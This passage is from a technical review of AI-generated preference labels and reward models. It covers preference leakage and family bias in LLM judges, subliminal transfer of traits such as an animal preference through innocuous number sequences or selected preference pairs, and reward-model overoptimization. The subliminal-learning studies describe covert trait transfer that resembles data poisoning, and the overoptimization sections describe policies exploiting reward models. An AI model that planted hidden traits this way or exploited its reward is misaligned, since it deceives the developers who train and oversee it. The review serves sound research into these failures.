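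The researchers gave 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, then fine-tuned copies of two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each copy on one generator's answers. Both students were pretrained versions, so they had no earlier chat training that could bring in another model's style. The three generators then acted as judges and compared the students in pairs on two sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

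The leakage score compares a student's win rate under its related judge, W_rel, with its average win rate under both judges:

score = (W_rel − W_avg) / W_avg, where W_avg = (W_rel + W_unrel) / 2

The final figure is the mean of the two students' scores. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, while Gemini gives its own student 60% and GPT-4o gives that one 40%. Each student's average win rate is 50%, the related judge is 10 points above it, and the score is 10/50, or 20%. For evenly matched students, the score is roughly the number of percentage points the win rate changes when the judge is switched. It doesn't measure how much of that gap comes from each judge.

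The table shows average scores in per cent, including later tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Generators and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5 | 0.9 |

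A score near zero means that the two judges gave the students about the same win rates. This could be because neither judge is biased or because both have the same taste, and comparing the two judges can't show which. A small human check suggests that GPT-4o and Llama have similar taste. Three annotators compared answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to their verdicts, Gemini favoured its students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. GPT-4o therefore seems to have had some bias that didn't show up in the comparison with Llama, so choosing a judge from a different developer doesn't guarantee independence.

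The individual scores are also rough. When Li and colleagues reworded the judging prompt, the Arena-Hard score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral students rose from 28.7% to 38.7%.

Leakage depended strongly on the type of relationship between generator and judge. With Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, it was 23.6% when generator and judge were the same model. It was still 19% to 22% when the generator was a Mistral model that had learned from the judge's answers. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were close relatives (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and to 2.8% with older ones. Training on the judge's outputs thus produced more leakage than belonging to its family. Developers rarely publish which models' outputs they trained on, which makes it harder to find an unrelated judge.

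### What increases and reduces leakage

Smaller students generally showed more leakage. The leakage score fell from 26.8% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama student to 23.4% for an 8-billion one, although in the Qwen 2.5 series it peaked at 3 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly pick up features that recur in the data, such as formatting. Leakage also grew with the share of the related model's text in the training data, and it did not disappear below any threshold.

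The training method made the largest difference. Fine-tuning on a generator's answers gave 23.6%, DPO on its preference labels gave 5.2%, and placing a few of its answers in the prompt gave −2.7%. The DPO result is the closest to reward-model training, because the related model labelled pairs of answers but didn't write any. An answer contains hundreds of tokens in the generator's style, whereas a label only records which of two texts is better.

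Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on writing and programming questions. Among the reasons judges gave for their verdicts, fairness showed more leakage than completeness. Leakage is therefore likely to be worst for the subjective qualities that preference data is supposed to capture.

The judges were biased toward their own students' answers even though they did no better than about chance when Li and colleagues asked them to recognize those answers. A small classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students had clearly picked up distinct styles. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

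Paraphrasing did not help in a second test, which used human labels. The judge was GPT-4, and some of the answers came from models trained on GPT outputs, such as Vicuna. Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model than the other model. The difference was 17.8 points without any correction, 18.7 with paraphrasing, 18.3 with a warning in the prompt and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Only contextual calibration reduced it substantially, to 7.3. This method estimates the judge's bias on similar held-out examples and subtracts it, so it needs some reliable labels.

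### Self-preference and family preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote, whereas preference leakage is its tendency to favour a different model that learned from related text. Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own answer for a good reason or be unable to tell which answer is right.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges choose their own inferior answers out of bias or because they can't tell which answer is better. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was inferior and replaced that answer with another model's inferior one. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, it isn't favouring itself. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5% and other models' wrong answers 7.6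 points more. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

Stronger judges may still have a real bias. On AlpacaEval, Qwen 2.5 judges' excess preference for their own inferior answers was about zero for the smallest model, 4.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 11.9 for the 32-billion one. Some of this preference could be reasonable disagreement, because the researchers used verdicts by three other models, collected for *Beyond the Surface* (2025), to decide which answers were inferior. Results also vary by judge. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own text and nine favoured the other model's.

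Evidence that judges favour their own model family is more consistent. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four, without letting any judge score its own text. Qwen's answers were the best, so a Qwen judge could prefer them without being biased. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and the other three judges gave them 54.4%, a lift of 7.6 points. The lifts ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and controlling for quality with human verdicts didn't reduce the effect.

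Familiarity statistically explains much of the family effect. A judge gave each token of its own family's text about twice the probability it gave to other text, and when Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the effect shrank by 61%. This is another reason for caution about the endogenous reward, which scores answers by these probabilities, although it doesn't establish that familiarity causes the preference.

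Position bias was even larger. The judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. Random errors alone can't produce a rate above 50%, because if a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, the two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Using an unrelated judge would not prevent this, because position bias doesn't depend on which model wrote the answers.

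### From biased judges to biased reward models

These figures describe judges during evaluation. The bias can enter a reward model only if such a judge also labels the model's training pairs. Suppose the judge picks its own family's answer in 56.7% of equally good pairs, which is 50% plus the average lift of 6.7 percentage points in Awuni and colleagues' study. A reward model that learns these labels perfectly will give that family's style a bonus of log(0.567/0.433), or 0.27 points.

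In best-of-N, this bonus would mostly cancel because all the answers come from one policy. It would matter more when a developer compares models by their scores, or when reinforcement learning can move the policy towards the favoured style. A developer can avoid most of the bonus by taking both answers in each pair from the same writer. UltraFeedback instead pairs answers from many different models.

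Released reward models respond to the styles of particular models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of one language model compared with others, and how this correlated with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but each of the five reward models had some between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative. They also cite Malik and colleagues' finding that reward models rank answers from their own base model's lineage slightly higher. This preference could come from Malik and colleagues' training data, which included 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, or from the base model, as with the values that Christian and colleagues traced to pretraining.

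The same five reward models had surface biases too. An older one favoured long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to prevent this, instead chose correct solutions less often when the solutions were wordy. All five preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant wrong one, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. In multiple-choice and free-form tests, the position of the correct answer also affected the scores.

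Human labels also have surface biases, so AI labels are not the only possible cause. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that features such as length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness correlated at 0.36 with the preferences of trained models, but at −0.12 with those of people. The gap suggests that training exaggerates such features, although it doesn't separate the effects of AI labels and the training method.

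Written principles don't reliably keep a judge's bias out of the labels. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gemma labelled pairs of answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those labels still rewarded sycophantic answers. Unlike an ordinary scalar head, this model computed its score from named behaviours, so the researchers could see the fault and force the sycophancy term to be zero or negative.

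Correcting one bias can also make another problem worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a test by Bu and colleagues in which two methods for removing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

### Traits passed on through unrelated text

A model can also pass a trait to a related model through text that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a teacher model instructed to love cats continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes everything except numbers. A student fine-tuned on the lists then names cats more often as its favourite animal.

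The effect has been reproduced, but only under some conditions. Nief and colleagues found it with low-rank adaptation, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when given the system prompt used in its training and in 12.9% when given an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the effect in Qwen and Gemma models but reports essentially none in Ministral.

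When the text is meaningless, a student picks up a teacher's traits much more readily if the two share a base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of answers after training on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. A Llama student trained on the same sequences named cats in only a few per cent of answers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a similar pattern for a skill. Unrelated text from a teacher trained to count letters raised the accuracy of a student built on the same model from about 27% to as much as 59.8%. A student built on a different model stayed at 9.5%, even though direct training could raise it to 80.9%.

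Preference labels can pass on traits too. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), an unbiased Qwen model wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge was a copy of the model instructed to love one animal. The sequence whose probability rose most under that instruction became the chosen answer, and the one whose probability rose least became the rejected answer.

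After DPO on these pairs, the student gave the judge's animal a higher probability than a control model did on 80% of question versions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 44% for pandas. With the labels reversed, the figures were 2%, 4% and 28%. When the same judge simply named which of two sequences it preferred, as LLM judges ordinarily do, the labels did not pass on the preference in the intended direction. A standard LLM judge therefore seems much less likely to transmit a trait like this than a method that uses the judge's probabilities.

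Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested a method of the second kind. Small Llama and Qwen students wrote made-up syllables or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's base model that favoured a particular animal, and the reward was the probability it assigned to the text. The preference passed to the student in 17 of 46 usable set-ups. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animals by several per cent, and rarely changed which animal the student named. Kim and Choi did not detect the effect in any set-up with a judge from the other family, or with larger judges, even from the student's own family. The effect depended on the student and judge sharing a base model, because a different model's preference raised the scores of different strings.

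A shared base model matters much less when the training data is in ordinary language. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that keeps the pairs in an existing preference dataset for which an instruction describing some trait most increases a teacher's preference for the chosen answer. The selected pairs look unrelated to the trait, but DPO on them strengthened it in the teacher (a small OLMo model) and in four other models, including Llama and Qwen. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Aden-Ali and colleagues suspect that most of Cloud and colleagues' attempts at transfer between different models failed because of the number format.

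This last result is the most relevant to filtering preference data, since a model's choice of which pairs to keep can pass on a trait even if every pair looks harmless. However, the researchers selected pairs specifically to pass on a trait. All of these experiments also trained text-generating models, so it is unknown whether a reward model with a scalar head would learn traits in the same way.

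### Checking a study for related models

Readers can check for these problems when a study names its models. Banerjee and colleagues used a Llama-based Tülu 3 model to write the synthetic answers, Qwen3 32B to label them and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to evaluate the policies. The three models come from different families, and the same model wrote both answers in each pair. Inheritance is harder to rule out, because Tülu 3's training data may include text from OpenAI models.

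Of the three trained policies, the Llama policy shared a base model with the writer, and the Qwen policy belonged to the labeller's family. The third, Olmo, had neither connection, yet it was the only one for which synthetic helpfulness data still beat the most expensive human data. Relatedness to the policy therefore can't explain the advantage of synthetic data. The second evaluator was another Qwen model, so its agreement with gpt-oss-20b is weaker evidence against bias from the labeller than agreement from a judge in a fourth family would be.

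### Unrelated judges, mixed panels and human test sets

Using a labeller and an evaluator from different model families is the easiest protection against bias, and the measured family lifts suggest that it removes several points of it. It can't remove preferences that most models share, and changing the evaluator can't remove a bias that the reward model has already learned in training.

A mixed panel reduces the influence of each judge. If one judge in four gives a candidate a lift of 6.7 points, the panel's average moves by about 1.7 points. The choice of members still matters, because in Awuni and colleagues' study, a panel with one judge related to one of the candidates changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across the four families. They recommend judging every pair in both orders, reporting how often the verdict flips, and showing how the results change with different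 panels.

*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, fitted a regression to the individual verdicts, with terms for how strict each judge was, how good each model's answers were, and whether the judge and the model came from the same family. Judges were slightly more lenient towards models from their own family, but correcting for this left the ranking of the models largely unchanged. The method can't detect a preference that all the judges share, because that would look like a difference in quality.

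A human-labelled test set can detect such a preference, and it can be far smaller than a training set. With 400 labelled pairs, the margin of error on an accuracy near 50% is about 5 points either way, which is small enough to detect a bias as large as the one Li and colleagues measured for GPT-4. At the prices assumed in the budget experiment, 400 labels would cost $520, or $4,000 from specialists. But the labels need to be reliable, and two of Awuni and colleagues' annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. The panel of models matched their shared verdict 57.1% of the time. The test pairs should also include answers from the policy that the reward model will score, because a bias towards one model's style may not appear in other models' answers.

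## Evidence from training policies on substitute rewards

A reward model can score well on a fixed test set and still be unsafe to train a policy with. An error on the test set affects only one pair of answers, but during training the policy keeps writing new answers, and the algorithm makes the highest-scoring ones more likely, including any that the reward model overrates.

Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to one kind of bad answer, which the policy writes once in 1,000 attempts. A benchmark with a few hundred pairs would probably contain no such answer. Best-of-16 would select one for 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 for 63%. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because each high score makes the policy more likely to write the same kind of answer again.

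### How quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can optimize a policy for a reward model's score before the policy's answers get worse. Measuring this with people would have required too many labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized policies for the proxy's score and checked the results with the gold model.

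They measured a policy's distance from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to write its own answers. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold reward R followed two formulas:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement as the policy moves away from its starting point. Both depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gain is 0.90 at N = 10, peaks at 1.25 near N = 1,400, and falls to 1.16 at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula based on results with up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

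Larger proxies and more data both gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons didn't help. A developer who can afford only 1,000 specialist labels may therefore have too few, although the proxies were GPT-3 models and a stronger base model may need fewer.

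A penalty for drifting from the starting policy didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance from that policy. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Selecting answers with high proxy scores favors answers the proxy overrates, which explains part of the gap between proxy and gold scores. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance, an answer 2 points above average on the proxy will be only 1 point above average on the gold model, on average. But a higher proxy score would still mean a higher expected gold score, so the eventual decline in gold scores must have another cause, such as errors that grow much larger on unusual answers.

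The experiment's main weakness is that the gold standard was itself a reward model. It had the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, and any mistake the proxies learned from its labels counted as correct. The curves therefore show when a policy's score from the gold model starts to fall, and human ratings might have fallen sooner.

Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judgments in place of the gold reward. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

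### How much optimization the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a simplified setting in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. The fraction p is the chance that any given answer is a candidate for a new prompt, which serves as a rough measure of how well the data generalize. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the data term, moving the policy further can't raise the limit and risks overoptimization.

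The formula implies that additional labels soon bring little benefit. With p at 1%, 10,000 comparisons give a data term of 5.3. In Banerjee and colleagues' budget experiment, the same money would buy about 1.3 million synthetic pairs, for a data term of 10.2. Using 130 times as much data therefore raises the limit by only 38%. Aouad and colleagues also proved that a developer can get within a constant factor of the limit, but their proof assumes that labelling errors are random. An LLM judge's consistent errors could keep the actual gain well below the limit.

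Tests of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. The plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. All of these tests selected or reweighted existing answers, so they don't show what happens when reinforcement learning changes a policy's weights.

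### Benchmark scores and trained policies

*Skywork-Reward-V2* compared open reward models and found that gains on RewardBench often don't carry over even to other benchmarks, so developers can't rely on that score to choose a reward model. For example, one Gemma-based reward model with 27 billion parameters scores 95.0 on RewardBench and averages 67.0 on the six other benchmarks in the paper's results. Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter model scores 85.2 on RewardBench but averages 68.6 on the others.

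Malik and colleagues tested the link to policies directly by training the same policy by PPO with each of 17 reward models. The policy started from a version of Tülu 3 8B fine-tuned on example answers but with no preference training. The table shows some of these reward models. The best-of-16 and PPO columns give average scores on different but overlapping sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1.

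| Starting model of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Same as the policy | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Same as the policy | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Same as the policy | Tülu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
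| Same as the policy | Tülu, higher learning rate | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Same as the policy | Deliberately bad | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Benchmark scores distinguished very bad reward models from good ones but were not useful for ranking the good ones. Nine reward models came from the policy's lineage and were trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, yet the resulting policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. DPO on the Tülu preference data, which doesn't use a separate reward model, scored 60.3, so PPO had little advantage over it even with the best reward model.

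The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did best in best-of-16 but poorly in PPO. The clearest comparison is between the second and fifth rows, which differ only in the starting model. The Llama-based reward model scored 9.4 points higher on the benchmark but produced a policy that scored 3.1 points lower. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues used a weaker drift penalty.

Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are both fine-tuned from the same Llama base model, so sharing a base model wasn't enough. The experiment doesn't explain why the later training stages matter so much. It also doesn't show how soon each policy began to decline, because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs.

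Malik and colleagues advise developers to follow the training recipe of a good reward model instead of downloading the finished model. Reusing weights therefore saves less, since each policy may need its own reward model. Developers can still reuse the preference data, although the weaker results with Skywork data alone suggest that the prompts should resemble those in policy training.

### Averaging reward models with the same preferences

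Another approach is to make the reward model harder to exploit. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) trained several reward models on the same preference pairs and averaged their weights. The models shared a pretrained base but had different data orders and slightly different training settings and starting checkpoints. Developers had previously averaged the scores of several reward models, which requires running all of them on every answer. Averaging the weights leaves only one model to run.

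Their simplified theory explains why averaging weights might also be more robust. In a two-layer network, a feature affects the score only if one layer detects it and the next layer uses it. Suppose 90% of training runs learn a sound feature, such as whether a summary covers the main point, and 20% learn an accidental one. Averaging scores gives the two features strengths of 0.9 and 0.2. Averaging weights reduces each feature in both layers, which squares the strengths to 0.81 and 0.04. The sound feature is then about 20 times as strong as the accidental one, compared with 4.5 times when scores are averaged.

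The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts. A large PaLM model labelled the training pairs and later judged the policies. Averaging two reward models changed accuracy on new pairs by less than one percentage point, so a benchmark would barely show the difference. The difference was much larger in reinforcement learning, where a policy trained on an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on the most accurate single reward model. Averaging ten reward models delayed the eventual decline in policy performance but didn't raise its peak.

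Because the same model served as labeller and judge, the win rate measures how well a policy satisfies that model. No people compared the summaries. The method also stayed ahead when the researchers randomly reversed 25% of the training labels, but it probably gives less protection against an LLM judge's consistent errors. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if all the reward models favour long summaries, their average probably will too.

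Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, create the variety inside one reward model:

1. They take a fine-tuned model and make eight copies, called experts, of its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.
2. One shared expert handles every token and has 75% of the weight. For each token, a small network called a router picks two, four or six of the other seven experts, which divide the remaining 25%.
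3. The whole model trains on preference pairs, so the experts become different from one another.
4. A weighted average merges the eight experts into one. The shared expert keeps its 75%, and a short calibration on 1,000 training pairs sets the weights of the others.

The merged reward model is the same size as an ordinary one and equally fast. Scoring with four separate reward models took four times as long. Training the merged model took about two hours, compared with one hour for an ordinary reward model and four hours for the four separate models.

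With an ordinary reward model built on TinyLlama 1.1B, the gold reward rose early in PPO and then collapsed, while the reward model's own score kept rising. With UMM-RM, the gold reward also declined after its peak but stayed well above its level with the ordinary model. The four- and six-expert versions of UMM-RM generally led to higher gold rewards than a WARM average of three reward models that differed only in learning rate. The table shows the percentage of each verdict GPT-4.1 nano gave on the policy trained with the six-expert version.

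| Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on an ordinary reward model | 36.4 | 42.3 | 21.3 |
| Policy trained on the mean score of four reward models | 22.0 | 60.4 | 17.6 |
| Policy trained on the lowest of the four scores | 28.3 | 60.2 | 11.5 |
| Starting policy, without PPO | 36.4 | 34.3 | 29.3 |

These gains come from very weak reward models. On one set of helpfulness pairs, the ordinary TinyLlama model was right 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing, and the six-expert version was right 57.6% of the time. Even the improved reward model gave its policy only a small lead over the starting policy. The four-expert version lost to the mean of four scores 17.1% of the time and beat it 11.8% of the time.

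It is also unclear how much of the robustness comes from merging. Gold reward generally kept rising throughout training with the unmerged six-expert model, whereas with the merged version it reached a higher peak and then declined. The gold model, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so mistakes in those data could cause errors in both.

### Merging in a domain model

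DogeRM also averages model weights, but it does so to add domain knowledge to a reward model. WARM averages reward models that have all learned the same preferences, which weakens whatever only one of them picked up. DogeRM takes the preferences from one model and the knowledge from another, so averaging can weaken both. The domain model may also add faults of its own. Evidence that WARM resists exploitation therefore does not show that a merged medical or mathematical reward model would resist it too.

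No known study trains a policy on a reward model merged with a domain model, so the closest evidence is the gains that Lin and colleagues reported from best-of-16 sampling. Sixteen samples correspond to a KL divergence of only 1.8, compared with 5.9 for the 1,000 samples that Gao and colleagues used.

The lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found adds another uncertainty. A merged reward model has weights from two fine-tuned models, and a policy usually starts from only one. The merged model might work better for a policy built on the same domain model than for a general chat model, but this too is untested.

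### Human judgments of the trained policies

Policies trained on AI labels have had more testing, but few tests used human raters. The main direct comparison is still the 2023 study by Lee and colleagues, in which raters preferred summaries from the AI-label and human-label policies equally often. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) relies on that study for its statement that the two methods perform comparably. There is no known replication with newer models and human raters.

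More recent comparisons use model judges. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, human labels clearly beat GPT-4o's on chat but led by only a percentage point on summaries. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini lowered the win rate on summaries from 59.2% to 56.4%, so the choice of AI labeller mattered more for summaries than the choice between humans and GPT-4o.

*GRAM-R²* (2025) reports that a policy trained by PPO on a self-trained reward model beat policies trained on several other reward models, including one from Skywork. GPT-4 judged the comparison, so it doesn't show which policy people would prefer. Li and colleagues' reinforcement learning on an endogenous reward doesn't show what people would prefer either, because they tested the resulting policy only on mathematics.

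Even the tie in the study by Lee and colleagues does not show which kind of reward model would fail first under heavier optimization. Two policies can be equally good when training stops even if one is still improving and the other is past its peak. Finding out would require human ratings at several points during training, which none of these studies collected for both kinds of label.
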